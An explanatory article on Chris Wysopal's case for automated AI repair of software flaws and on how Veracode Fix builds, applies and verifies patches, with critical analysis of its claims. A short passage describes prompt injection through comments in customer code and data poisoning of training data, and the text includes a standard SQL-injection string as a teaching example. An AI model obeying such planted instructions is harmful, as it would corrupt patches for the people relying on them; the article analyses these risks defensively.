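# Chris Wysopal on using AI to fix software flaws, and the Veracode Fix tool

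## Why Wysopal wants AI to fix code

Chris Wysopal is a computer-security researcher and a co-founder of Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws in software. He argues that programmers who work with AI now create these flaws faster than people can fix them, so AI has to do much of the fixing too. Veracode applies this idea in Veracode Fix, a product launched in 2023 that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to propose fixes for flaws that the company's scanner has found.

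Wysopal started out as a hacker. In the 1990s he belonged to the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a Boston group that became known for publicizing insecure software. He testified before the US Senate on May 19, 1998. The host of Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025), a podcast interview with him, recalls the warning that a small group of hackers could take down the whole internet in thirty minutes. Wysopal later became vice president of research and development at the consultancy @stake, which Symantec bought, and he co-founded Veracode in 2006. His August 2024 slides list him as Veracode's chief technology officer. By September 2025 he was its Chief Security Evangelist, a title Veracode (2026) also used in a July 2026 press release.

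A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in code that an attacker may be able to exploit. In SQL injection, for example, a program inserts a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor who types a command of their own may be able to read or delete other people's records. Static analysis means examining a program's code for flaws without running it. Veracode has been doing this for about twenty years. Security debt means known flaws that have gone unfixed for a long time. Veracode's Chris Eng sets the threshold at one year in *Managing security debt*.

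### The argument from speed

Wysopal laid out his case in August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, starting with what the models learn from. "The LLMs write code like software developers write code," he said, according to SC Media (2024), and developers don't write secure code. Much of the training material is open-source software, which anyone can publish. He said it "ages like milk" because the old code stays online unchanged while attackers discover new tricks.

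A year later, in the interview with Strike Graph, Wysopal said that the share of AI-written answers that were at least valid code had risen from roughly 50% to 95% over about two years, while security had stayed flat. His theory is that AI developers check whether a program builds before they train on it, but nobody checks whether it is secure. If he is right, developers could fix the problem at the source by filtering the training data for security too. Wysopal expects that models can improve this way, but he had not yet seen any sign of it.

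One slide in Wysopal's talk *From HAL to HALT* lists three effects of AI coding: less reuse of existing code, faster writing and a density of vulnerabilities similar to that of human code. Together, these give "Increased Vulnerability Velocity". The speed matters because repair was already slow. According to SC Media, Wysopal said that only about 20% of applications fix more than a tenth of their flaws in an average month. In his slides, a fix takes months because someone has to find the flaw, decide whether it matters, open a ticket, train the developer and wait for a manual fix.

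In a hypothetical example, a team creates 100 flaws a month and fixes 100, so its backlog holds steady. With an AI assistant, the team writes 50% more code (the speed-up Wysopal cited in 2024) at the same flaw rate, so it creates 150 flaws a month. If it still fixes 100, the backlog grows by 50 a month, or 600 in a year. After that year, the oldest of the extra flaws start to become security debt. To keep the backlog steady, the team must fix 50% more flaws each month or cut its flaw rate by a third. If AI doubles the team's output, it must double its fixes or halve its flaw rate.

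Wysopal proposed speeding up the repairs. "Automated fixing is the only way to fix this," he said that week, as quoted by Mitchell (2024) in *Code security leader says artificial intelligence mimics human errors but offers solutions*. The slides show a process that takes minutes instead of months, in which software recommends a fix and a person reviews and tests it.

"Only" was too strong even then, because the same slides include advice to mention security in prompts, which is meant to lower the flaw rate. By September 2025 Wysopal was calling AI-based fixing "one good way of keeping up" until models learn to write secure code. This more modest claim is easier to defend. It makes automated repair a stopgap whose value depends on how long models keep writing insecure code.

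Wysopal wanted a model built and trained to fix code, with vetted examples to learn from. He said at Black Hat that ChatGPT was "nowhere near reliable enough" for the job. In 2025 he added that fixing flaws suits a language model because a fix is usually local. The model needs to see one class or method, perhaps 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and someone has already pointed to the faulty line. He still preferred static analysis for finding flaws, which can mean following data through hundreds of thousands of lines.

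### Two old studies and one misquotation

Wysopal cited academic studies on his slide to support his claim that AI code is as flawed as human code. In a New York University study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, 41% of 1,689 generated programs contained vulnerabilities. In a Wuhan University study of 435 Copilot snippets that researchers found in code repositories, 36% had security weaknesses. The snippets were in six programming languages.

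SC Media misreported the first figure, saying that Copilot's code was "41% more likely" to contain vulnerabilities. If people wrote flawed programs 20% of the time, code that was 41% more likely to be flawed would be flawed about 28% of the time. But the figure on the slide is the share of Copilot's programs that contained vulnerabilities, with no human programs for comparison. Neither number on the slide shows whether AI does better or worse than people. The magazine concluded that AI code is less secure, and Wysopal described the density as "similar" on his slide, but the studies as he cited them support neither claim.

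Both studies are also old and tested early versions of one product, so they don't show what models do in late 2026. Wysopal's main evidence about current models comes from his own company.

### What Veracode has measured since

Veracode published its first GenAI Code Security Report in July 2025. Its researchers wrote 80 small tasks, each a partial program with a comment describing the missing part, and had more than 100 models complete them. The prompts did not mention security. Veracode then scanned the results with its static analysis and announced that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities "in 45% of cases" (Veracode, 2025).

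Wysopal has described the cases as tasks "where security is needed", so the 45% failure rate doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is flawed. He also told Strike Graph that a model could have created vulnerabilities the scanner didn't find. In the same interview, he called the 45% very similar to the human rate but gave no figure for humans.

The average hardly moved over the next year. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported that 56% of answers passed in July 2026, against 55% the year before. Gains in other skills did not fully carry over to this test. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest cybersecurity model yet, but Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* (2026) reported that it scored only two points above GPT-5.5 overall, despite a 15-point gain in Python.

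On October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) reported what it called the first meaningful gain. The average pass rate had reached 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared the lead at 73%. Veracode said the top score broke a previous high of 68%, but its October 2025 release had credited GPT-5 Mini with 72% (Veracode, 2025), which makes the increase one percentage point.

The most careful outside reading comes from a software blogger, Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, who set out the pass rates by type of flaw:

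| Type of flaw | How it arises | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses an outdated or breakable method of encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | User input becomes part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Untrusted text goes into a web page without neutralizing | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | User input reaches a log file unfiltered | 12% | 12.6% |

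Only the results for cross-site scripting improved noticeably. Vonk says this is because the fix nearly always follows the same pattern, which a model can learn from recent code, whereas preventing log injection requires tracing data through the whole application. In a TechTarget interview that Vonk quotes, Wysopal says a model has to know which inputs come from users and where they end up, and he doesn't think the cross-site scripting gains prove that it knows this.

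Vonk also couldn't reconcile the numbers. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the averages are only 50.4% across the four flaw types, 52.9% across the four languages, 55% for larger models and 51% for small ones. There may be an innocent reason, such as unequal numbers of tasks per category. The number of models also grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from newer models joining the list. A plain average of the four flaw types rises by little more than one point between the two tests, compared with six points in the headline figure.

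Veracode also sells the remedy. Vonk points out that in the post announcing these results, the company concludes that a middling model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without one. That could well be true, but Veracode chose the tasks, supplied the judge and profits from a low score, which is a good reason for somebody else to run the same test.

Still, the headline numbers, if right, complicate Wysopal's argument. If people fail about as often as the models of 2025 did, 45% of the time, then a model that fails 27% of the time writes cleaner code than people do. In the illustration, the team that writes 50% more code would then create about 90 flaws a month, fewer than the 100 it can fix, and its backlog would shrink. At double the output it would create about 120, and the backlog would grow again. The break-even point is roughly 1.7 times the old output. In 2025 Wysopal guessed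 at a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times and imagined waking up one year to find it was five. At that speed, even the best model in the October test would leave the team with 300 new flaws a month.

So for teams with the best models, the case now rests on the volume of code and no longer on AI code being as bad as human code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts AI's share of committed code, meaning code that developers have saved into a project, at about half in organizations that have adopted the tools. That is a lot of code, though the share doesn't show how much the total has grown.

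In his Black Hat talk, Wysopal predicted that AI's flawed output would end up in training data and raise the error rate. So far, the rate in Veracode's tests has stayed level or fallen.

### From new flaws to old ones

In 2026 Wysopal shifted his emphasis to how quickly AI can find existing flaws. "We are compressing time," he says in Veracode's *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately*, meaning that flaws that went unnoticed for years now come to light within months. This gives the backlog a second source. A team that stopped using AI assistants tomorrow would still face many newly discovered flaws in code that people wrote a decade ago. It also weakens the hope that better code-writing models will solve the problem, since they don't fix code that already exists. This seems a stronger reason for automated repair than the one he gave in 2024.

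According to the same article, security debt affects 82% of organizations, up from 74% a year earlier, and 60% carry critical debt, meaning severe flaws that attackers could readily exploit. The trend fits Wysopal's account but can't confirm it. The figures count organizations with any such debt, not how much each has, and they don't separate flaws that AI introduced from flaws that people introduced or that better scanning found.

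Wysopal (2026) still described a growing security gap that autumn in a TechRadar opinion article, *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. The article appeared ten days before Veracode announced its October gains.

Wysopal's view could be described as fighting AI with AI, though the phrase does not appear in his Black Hat slides or in the 2025 interview. A security executive named Lindner voiced the idea in Fortune in March 2025, and the vendor ReversingLabs writes of "using AI to battle AI coding" when it discusses the advice of Randolph Barr, another executive. The description is slightly inaccurate for Wysopal's account, in which the coding assistant is fast but error-prone, not hostile, and a conventional scanner finds the flaws that a second AI then fixes. The phrase fits better where attackers use AI to search for the old flaws and defenders use it to close them first.

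The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that defenders win that contest only if AI can patch reliably and the patches then get installed. The first condition affects the arithmetic above. If a tool's fixes were right half the time, it would have to attempt 100 repairs a month to fix 50 extra flaws, and someone would have to notice which 50 failed. A failed repair that nobody notices is worse than an open ticket, because the team stops looking at that flaw.

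The second condition affects some software more than others. A company that runs its own website can put a repaired version online the same day, and every visitor gets it. But when software runs on customers' machines, a repair doesn't protect a customer until they install it, and a tool that writes patches in minutes doesn't shorten that wait.

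## How Veracode Fix writes a patch

Veracode began working on reliable patches around 2019, when its leaders decided that fixing flaws was the most important problem in application security. The work took four years and required buying another company, according to Veracode's 2023 white paper *Veracode Fix and the Future of Intelligent Software Security*. Veracode (2023) announced the product on April 18, 2023, and made it generally available that June for programs written in Java and C#.

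Veracode's *Fix updates* (2024) shows that the tool gained support for JavaScript and TypeScript in October 2023, then Python, PHP, Kotlin, Scala, Go and Ruby between February and August 2024. Veracode (2025) put the total at 11 languages when it announced a US patent on the tool on April 9, 2025. Its 2026 data sheet also lists 11, including COBOL, an old language still common in banking.

Fix now has a second branch, which repairs flaws in the open-source libraries a program depends on. The launch announcement mentioned such flaws, but Veracode was still signing up early users for this branch in March 2026. It works differently, with access to the customer's full source code. The rest of this section is about the original branch, which fixes flaws that static analysis finds in a customer's own code.

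### From finding to patch

Fix starts from a finding, which is a report by Veracode's scanner of a single flaw in the code. The finding gives the line and the type of flaw, identified by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of flaw types. The scan results also include a data path, the route outside input takes to the flawed line.

Veracode Fix also uses reference patches written by Veracode's researchers, each a sample fix for one type of flaw. Veracode's *How to Decide Whether Vulnerability Remediation Augmented by Generative AI Reduces or Incurs Risk* explains that the AI system uses the data path and selects from these patches. The model then receives the chosen patch with a small piece of the customer's code, and rewrites the code to match. The tool returns one or more candidate patches for a developer to review.

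The 2026 data sheet names four parts: fixed code, vulnerable code, a vulnerable reference and a fixed reference. They look like the terms of an analogy, in which the model has to write a patch that relates to the customer's code as the fixed reference relates to the vulnerable one.

Suppose a Java program looks up a customer by a name that a visitor typed into a web form. This example is an illustration, not output from the tool:

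```java
String name = request.getParameter("name");
String sql = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'";
Statement stmt = conn.createStatement();
ResultSet rows = stmt.executeQuery(sql);
```

The second line joins the visitor's text to the database command. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's email address. The scanner would report CWE-89, SQL injection, on the last line, with a data path from `getParameter` through `name` and `sql` to `executeQuery`.

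The reference patch might look like this:

```java
// Vulnerable reference
String q = "SELECT a FROM t WHERE b = '" + input + "'";
ResultSet r = c.createStatement().executeQuery(q);

// Fixed reference
PreparedStatement p = c.prepareStatement("SELECT a FROM t WHERE b = ?");
p.setString(1, input);
ResultSet r = p.executeQuery();
```

The model applies the same change to the customer's code:

```java
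String name = request.getParameter("name");
String sql = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?";
PreparedStatement stmt = conn.prepareStatement(sql);
stmt.setString(1, name);
ResultSet rows = stmt.executeQuery();
```

The result is a parameterized query. The question mark is a placeholder for a value, and the database never treats that value as part of the command. If the visitor tries the same trick again, the program searches for a customer whose name is `' OR '1'='1`.

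To write this patch, the model had to copy the structure of the solution and keep the customer's table, column and variable names, neither of which required knowledge of what SQL injection is.

### A model that need not understand security

Veracode Fix deliberately uses a model that is "fundamentally unaware of security flaws" and only rewrites code to match a template, according to *AI Code Remediation Done Right*, a Veracode white paper from December 2024. Veracode rejected the obvious alternative of training a model on solutions to common flaws, then giving it the faulty code and a CWE number. Veracode reasoned that this approach would depend too much on the AI's grasp of the flaw, the answers could vary too much, and each new flaw type would require changing the model.

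GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, has proposed the same idea. Its *Investigate requiring specific fixes to integrate with vulnerable code sample* suggests putting a verified fix for each flaw type and language into the prompt, because a model without one may produce an incomplete or incorrect fix.

The approach seems well suited to log injection, because by the time Fix runs, the scanner has already traced which inputs reach the log.

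But a model can still adapt a correct template wrongly. Suppose the visitor also chooses which column to sort by, and the program adds that choice to the command after `ORDER BY`. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name. A model that followed the template exactly would write `ORDER BY ?`, which would remove the injection flaw, but in many databases the program would stop sorting properly without raising an error. The right fix is to check the visitor's choice against a list of permitted columns, which requires a different reference patch. Some part of the system has to detect when two findings with the same CWE number need different fixes, and a model without security knowledge is poorly suited to that task.

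The small snippet could also lead Fix to write a patch that doesn't work. Veracode says Fix needs only "the smallest effective snippet" of a customer's code, and in its current documentation it describes "limited context per call". If one method in the example builds `sql`, another runs it, and the model sees only the second, the model could swap in `prepareStatement(sql)` and produce something that looks much like the reference patch. But the visitor's text would already be inside `sql`, so the attack would still work. Fix could avoid this if it uses the data path to decide which code to include, but Veracode doesn't explain in the white paper how it chooses the snippet.

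Some missing context is outside the source file. In late-2023 documentation, available in an unofficial copy, Veracode warns that a fix may import a new library without adding it to the file that lists the project's libraries, so the program may not compile. Veracode also discusses replacing MD5, an outdated algorithm for turning data into short codes called hashes. After that fix, the customer must update any stored hashes. If those hashes represent passwords, changing only the code could lock users out.

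Veracode also somewhat overstates how consistent Fix is. It says its tightly controlled prompts "essentially" eliminate variation, and its blog post calls the output "guaranteed". Controlled prompts should narrow the range of answers, but every customer's code is different, and Fix can return several candidates for one flaw. If a template is wrong, the same mistake can reach every customer with that flaw, though Veracode can correct the template once for everybody.

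The claim that new flaw types don't require retraining is plausible, since Veracode can add a reference patch without changing the model. But the number of flaw types Fix handles within each language hasn't grown quickly. Fix handled three flaw types in Go in April 2024, and the 2026 data sheet lists the same three, which don't include SQL injection. For Java, Veracode listed 12 types in spring 2024 and now lists 13. For PHP, the number fell from five to four. Retraining may never have been the main bottleneck, because people still have to write and test each reference patch.

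### Training data or prompt?

Veracode has described the role of reference patches in two ways. In its 2023 white paper, it wrote that Fix "is trained on" a curated set of them. In its December 2024 paper, it described them as "part of the prompt, not the model". The difference matters because training a model on the patches would be close to the design Veracode says it rejected.

Wysopal's "Fix Approach" slide, from Black Hat in 2024, fits the earlier description. Its diagram connects a curated, proprietary dataset and supervised learning (training on examples paired with the right answers) to a "Fix LLM", which turns a user's prompt into suggested fixes. The slide shows no reference patch in the prompt. It also doesn't name the product, but two months later Veracode's security chief, Iqbal (2024), showed nearly the same diagram in *Crossroads of AppSec & Gen-AI* as the "Veracode Fix Approach".

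The public accounts of Veracode's patents don't settle how Fix writes a patch. When Veracode announced the 2025 patent, US12229040B2, it still described the tool as "trained on" its knowledge base. Verdict's *Veracode files patent for software project flaw detection and fix suggestion method* summarizes an application, US20230409464A1, that combines two methods. One matches fix templates to flaws, and the other trains a series of models to produce fixes from the flaw type and the structure of the code. The summary doesn't mention putting a template in a prompt. This may not be the application that led to the 2025 patent, and companies often patent methods they don't use in their products.

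Most likely, both descriptions were true. Veracode could train a model on many examples of a reference patch and its application, then supply the relevant patch in the prompt when a customer asks for a fix. Veracode's September 2025 data sheet supports this reading, since it describes both an AI trained on the four-part patches and prompts built from secure examples.

By 2026 Veracode had changed its wording again. It now says that Fix draws its "context" from reference patches and uses "more powerful models", which it doesn't name. If these are general-purpose models, they have almost certainly learned about SQL injection from their training data, so "fundamentally unaware" no longer describes them. That might be an improvement, because a model that has learned why the placeholder is there is more likely to detect the `ORDER BY` problem, though it may also stray further from the template.

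### Whose code the model learned from

Veracode also presents its curated data as protection against legal trouble and sabotage. A model trained on public code might reproduce somebody's licensed work, and an attacker might plant malicious code where AI developers will collect it, which is called data poisoning. Wysopal listed both risks at Black Hat. Veracode says it doesn't train Fix on open-source code and that the solutions it supplies are "free from any claims".

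But a language model needs far more text to learn Java than a team of security researchers could write. Veracode's blog post refers to "a GPT tuned on a curated dataset", which suggests that the company gave a general model extra training. If so, curating the extra data would not change what the general model had already been trained on. The late-2023 documentation says the patches "come from real-world code", but the white paper from the same year says that Fix is not trained on code "in-the-wild". Perhaps Veracode's researchers collected real examples and rewrote them, but neither document says so.

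Veracode is clearer about customers' code, which it says it never uses to train the model. According to the late-2023 documentation, Fix uploads a copy of the source file and discards it after applying the patch. Yet the patent application that Verdict summarizes includes using the fixes developers choose as further training data. Another application, covered in Verdict's *Veracode files patent for privacy preserving deidentification of program code for flaw remediation*, is about removing identifying details from fixes that belong to particular organizations. These applications aren't evidence that Veracode has broken its promise, but they do suggest that it considered learning from customers' repairs. Customers are therefore relying on the company's policy rather than a technical barrier.

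The 2026 data sheet makes the strongest claim, that Fix "eliminates" intellectual-property risks, poisoning and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Veracode builds the prompts itself, which helps, but they have to include the customer's code, and anyone who can add a comment to that code could try to slip in an instruction. A narrow task and a fixed template probably make this harder, but they don't eliminate the risk.

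### What 74% means

At launch, Veracode said that Fix generates recommended fixes for 72% of its scanner's Java findings. The figure soon rose to 74%, which Veracode described as the share of Java flaws that "can potentially be fixed" without manual coding. Both figures measure how often the tool offers a fix, not whether the fix is correct.

If the scanner reports 1,000 Java findings and 740 belong to supported types, coverage is 74%. If 80% of the resulting patches were correct, Fix would repair 592 flaws, or 59% of the total. If 50% were correct, it would repair 370. The 80% and 50% are made up. Some of the 740 may also be false alarms, with nothing to repair.

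A short list of flaw types can cover so much because a few types account for most findings. Veracode's *A Smarter Way to Secure Apps* (2024) charts the ten most common in Java, and the 2026 data sheet includes eight of them. The 2024 paper labels its 74% figure as findings with "CWE coverage", but elsewhere it says Fix can address 80% of Java issues and, in another passage, 92% of Java vulnerabilities. For JavaScript it gives both 60% and 98%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so the labeled 74% figure is the safest to use.

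The same paper reports that Fix cut the time to repair one log injection flaw in Java from 35 minutes to 3 in controlled tests, and that a customer with 2,000 open flaws could save more than six months of developer effort. Saving 32 minutes on each of 2,000 flaws comes to about 1,070 hours, or between six and seven months of full-time work. But that assumes Fix can handle all 2,000 and that every flaw takes as long as the one in the test. At 74% coverage, the saving drops to about five months, before subtracting any time developers spend on bad patches.

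More recently, Veracode has advertised "92% of Critical Flaws Fixed". In the September 2025 data sheet, Veracode described the tool only as "addressing" 92% of critical open flaws, which again sounds like coverage. Neither sheet includes a test of how many patches worked.

In a sample run that Veracode published in spring 2024, Fix patched eight of nine flaws in a JavaScript program. The ninth was an open redirect, which lets an attacker send visitors to another website. Fix didn't yet support that type of flaw in JavaScript. The printout gives the file and line of each patch, but no test results.

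## How the suggested fixes are checked

Veracode Fix partly checks its own patches, but *Applying fixes to flaws*, a page of the product's documentation, tells customers to rebuild the program and scan it again themselves, and to run their usual tests if the build fails. The safety of a patch therefore depends a good deal on who receives it and how carefully they check it.

### The finding and the ranking

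Fix acts on the scanner's findings, which may themselves be wrong. In its December 2024 white paper, Veracode calls its findings "highly accurate" but gives no figure. Latio's *The Actually Useful Product Guide* (2025), an industry analyst's report, says most static-analysis findings are false positives. That is a sweeping claim about the whole market, not a measurement of Veracode's scanner.

A false alarm can do more harm when a tool tries to fix it. A developer who investigates one may realize that nothing is wrong and close the ticket, but Veracode doesn't describe a step in which Fix checks whether a flaw is real. For example, a program may already escape visitors' text before displaying it, but use a function that the scanner doesn't recognize. A patch could escape the text a second time, and the page would show the customer name Smith & Sons as `Smith &amp; Sons`.

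When Fix offers several patches for one flaw, it puts its recommendation first. Veracode says this is "typically the best option" but doesn't explain how the ranking works or how often it is right. A poor ranking matters much more in the automatic modes, which always take the first patch, than when a developer reads the whole list.

When Veracode Fix works through a whole directory of files, it skips any patch that might break the program, according to Veracode's command reference, which doesn't explain how the tool determines this. Veracode's 2026 data sheet also excludes six flaw types from batch mode, leaving 10 of the 13 that Fix supports in Java. One of the six is outdated cryptography, which is sensible to exclude because replacing MD5 can mean updating every stored hash. Veracode also advertises "built-in quality gates" without saying what they test.

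### When a person sees the change

In its 2023 white paper, Veracode promised that Fix "does NOT automatically change or modify customers' code" and that a developer would review and select each fix. In April 2024, Veracode announced a batch mode that applies the top-ranked fix to every flaw it can handle in a directory. In the same announcement, the company said that Fix could patch a single flaw "without further intervention". The single-flaw option already appears in the unofficial copy of Veracode's late-2023 documentation.

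When a person first sees a patch depends on how the customer runs the tool:

| Way of using Fix | What the tool does | When a person can first see the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Lists possible patches and waits for a choice | Before the file changes |
| Single flaw, automatic | Writes the top patch into the file | After the file changes |
| Whole directory (batch) | Writes the top patch for each eligible flaw | After all the files change |
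| GitHub comments | Posts suggested patches beside the code | Before the file changes |
| GitHub pull request | Puts the patches in a separate branch | After the branch changes, but before anyone merges it |

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before merging them into the main version of a program.

Batch mode contradicts the 2023 promise, taken literally, because the tool selects the patches and the developer reviews them afterwards. The two are consistent only if "customers' code" means the shared version of the program that the team releases. Batch mode changes a working copy, somebody has to start it, and the team can undo the result with Git, the version-control system that Fix requires. Veracode takes this narrower view on its current product page, which places "human judgment at the point of merge".

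The narrower promise is reasonable, but it depends on the customer's rules. In the batch announcement, Veracode says customers can write a script that scans, applies patches and rescans until it has dealt with every flaw of a chosen severity. A team could easily add a line that releases the result. In its GitHub setup instructions, Veracode asks customers to let automated workflows "create and approve pull requests". Veracode expects a person to approve them, but the customer has to make that compulsory.

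Some of Veracode's wording still overstates how much people supervise Fix. The 2026 data sheet says developers "review and approve before applying", but the directory command doesn't work that way. The product page says "Nothing runs unattended", but Veracode's documentation says the part of Fix for open-source libraries is designed for "automated or unattended" use.

### Approving a fix for an unfamiliar flaw

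In his 2024 Black Hat talk, Wysopal warned that developers trust AI-written code too much, which is a reason to doubt their review of suggested fixes. He cited studies from Stanford and Purdue.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) reported the Stanford study in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They randomly assigned participants to work with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The final groups had 33 people with the assistant and 14 without, and most were students. Participants wrote short programs for tasks such as encrypting text or adding a record to a database. On four of the five tasks analyzed, people with the assistant wrote insecure answers more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

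An experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found a less clear effect. People who used an assistant to write code in C produced only 10% more security bugs, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

In the Purdue study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. In a separate test, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. According to SC Media's report of Wysopal's talk, 77% of the preferred answers were wrong.

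These results come from early models, and the 52% figure can't be used to estimate how often Fix is wrong today. Nobody in either study was asked to review a security patch. The finding about people may have aged less. The Purdue participants said they had preferred some incorrect answers because the answers were comprehensive and well written. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot.

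By Veracode's own account, many of its users are poorly equipped to spot errors in the suggested fixes. Veracode says in its 2024 white paper that developers often have to fix flaws in code they may not have written, without the security training to do it easily. Fix lets them move from interpreting findings and researching solutions to "reviewing and approving" patches. But developers learn what a correct patch should look like by interpreting the finding. If a repair that took 35 minutes now takes 3, some of the time saved probably comes from skipping that step.

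A developer who has only heard that placeholders prevent SQL injection will approve the faulty `ORDER BY ?` patch described earlier, because it contains a placeholder. Only someone who knows how placeholders work will notice that one can't stand in for a column name.

In Forrester's *Veracode Fix Improves Mean Time To Remediate Flaws By 200%*, which Veracode commissioned, a customer's security leader says that developers could read and understand the fixes, but that is one manager's impression. Veracode says on its product page that developers can trust the suggestions without having a senior engineer verify them line by line. If customers take that advice, human review becomes a weaker safeguard than the company's other statements imply.

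A better defense of Fix is that a narrow patch from a known template should be easier to review than open-ended code. The reviewer knows where the flaw is and can compare a few changed lines with a standard solution, whereas the Stanford participants had to judge code for a whole task. This is plausible, and the template would help most if Veracode showed the reference patch beside the suggested one. But a template doesn't help with a mistake outside the changed lines, such as a database command that another method has already assembled. Pixee, a company with a rival product, also favors a constrained generator, but warns in *How to validate AI-generated security fixes before merging* that a bad fix "can look identical to a good one" when a reviewer compares the old and new lines.

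Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes in template patches than in open-ended code. The closest experiments measured people's preferences. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes one on PAR, an earlier tool that followed patterns from human-written patches. PAR's creators studied whether people would accept its patches, but people can accept bad ones.

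In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. All the patches compiled and passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants favored patches that made the repair clear, preserved the program's behavior and looked easy to install. When the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one of the two patches, some participants switched to that one, so reviewers don't always trust AI too much.

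Users of Veracode Fix might well be less suspicious of its patches than people who paste code from a chatbot, because Fix is a specialized tool from a well-known security company. Iannone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papotti and colleagues, in which reviewers accepted patches more readily from a specialized security tool than from a general repair tool.

### Compilation and tests

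Veracode says Fix "tries to verify" that its patches compile, but warns that some may not work with a customer's program or build environment. It therefore recommends rebuilding after every repair. Rebuilding catches errors such as a missing semicolon or a library that the project doesn't list. It wouldn't catch the `ORDER BY` mistake, because the Java code around the faulty command is valid.

A test that checks the order of the results would catch it. But ordinary tests mostly check that a program does what its users want, and few imitate an attacker, so a patch that changes nothing important could pass them all.

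Batch mode also makes failures harder to trace. Customers can apply many patches before rebuilding, but Veracode notes that troubleshooting may be easier with fewer changes at a time. Veracode also says that "Even if an applied fix breaks a build, the flaw is still fixed." This is too generous, because a program that doesn't build can't replace the vulnerable version already in use, and the developer who gets it building again may undo the fix.

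Google's repair tool, CodeMender, does more of the checking itself. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, it applies the patch to a copy of the code, compiles it and runs the customer's tests. It then repeats the attack that proved the flaw was real. Fix relies on static analysis, which doesn't run the program and so doesn't supply a working attack to repeat.

### The repeat scan

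Veracode also recommends scanning the program again to see whether the flaw is still there. This method is standard, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, lists several research tools that use it to validate patches. The scan takes few resources and can show that a patch went in the wrong place or introduced another flaw that the scanner recognizes.

But the scanner that found the flaw also checks the fix, so a clean result shows only that its rule no longer fires. For example, its rule for cross-site scripting might look for visitors' text that reaches a web page without passing through an approved cleansing function. A patch might add a function that makes text safe in the body of a page, even though the program inserts this text into JavaScript, which needs different treatment. If the rule checks only that some approved function is present, the warning disappears but the attack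 may still work. A patch could also remove the warning by moving the data along a path the scanner can't trace.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 patches, if 30 were wrong and the repeat scan caught 20 of those, 80 flaws would disappear from the team's list, though 10 of them would still be in the code. The scripted loop in Veracode's batch announcement would count all 80 as successes. An unrelated scanner would be a better check, though scanners of this kind can share blind spots. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* that rule-based scanners flagged only a minority of AI-written repairs that contained deliberately placed flaws.

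Scanners can also report a flaw that has already been fixed. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026) describes a program written in Rust that used memory after releasing it. After the repair, the scanner LockBud still reported the flaw, but a second tool, which checks the program as it runs, no longer found it.

Veracode tells customers that findings which survive a rescan "might be false positives", and that they should then mitigate them in its platform. But a finding might also remain because the patch failed. The documentation doesn't explain how to tell the difference, and a developer who never understood the flaw will struggle to do so.

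### What the OpenSSF recommends

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes advice for people who use AI to repair software. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler says that AI can be especially good at repairs confined to a few neighboring lines once someone has told it what to fix. Veracode designed Fix for this kind of repair. But Wheeler warns that a patch may fix only a special case, add a new vulnerability or interfere with the program's normal operation, and that blocking one known attack isn't a full repair.

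Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write in a related guide, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, that using AI well takes "more expertise" and that people who don't understand the problem will get worse results. They want developers to have time to learn the tools and evaluate their output. They also advise people who report flaws to supply a proof of concept (an input or small program that triggers the flaw) and test cases that will show if the flaw comes back.

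A Fix customer could do the same for the SQL injection example. One test would enter `' OR '1'='1` and check that the program returns no customers. Another would look up a customer named O'Brien, whose apostrophe would have broken the original command, and check that the program returns the right email address. A developer would have to understand the flaw to write these tests, but could then run them on every later patch.

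## What outside studies show about AI-written security fixes

Forrester's commissioned study of Veracode Fix is based on an interview with one person, a security leader at an insurance company with about 6,000 developers. The company ran a trial comparing Fix with manual work and with an older automated tool. According to the study's title, Fix improved the average time to repair a flaw "by 200%".

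A 200% cut in repair time is literally impossible, because a 100% cut would already bring the time to zero. The usual reading is that repairs became three times as fast, so a 15-minute job would take 5. But the interviewee, who named the older tool as the baseline for the 200%, gave figures of about 150 minutes by hand, 15 with the older tool and 12 with Fix. By those figures, Fix is 12.5 times as fast as manual work but only 25% faster than the older tool.

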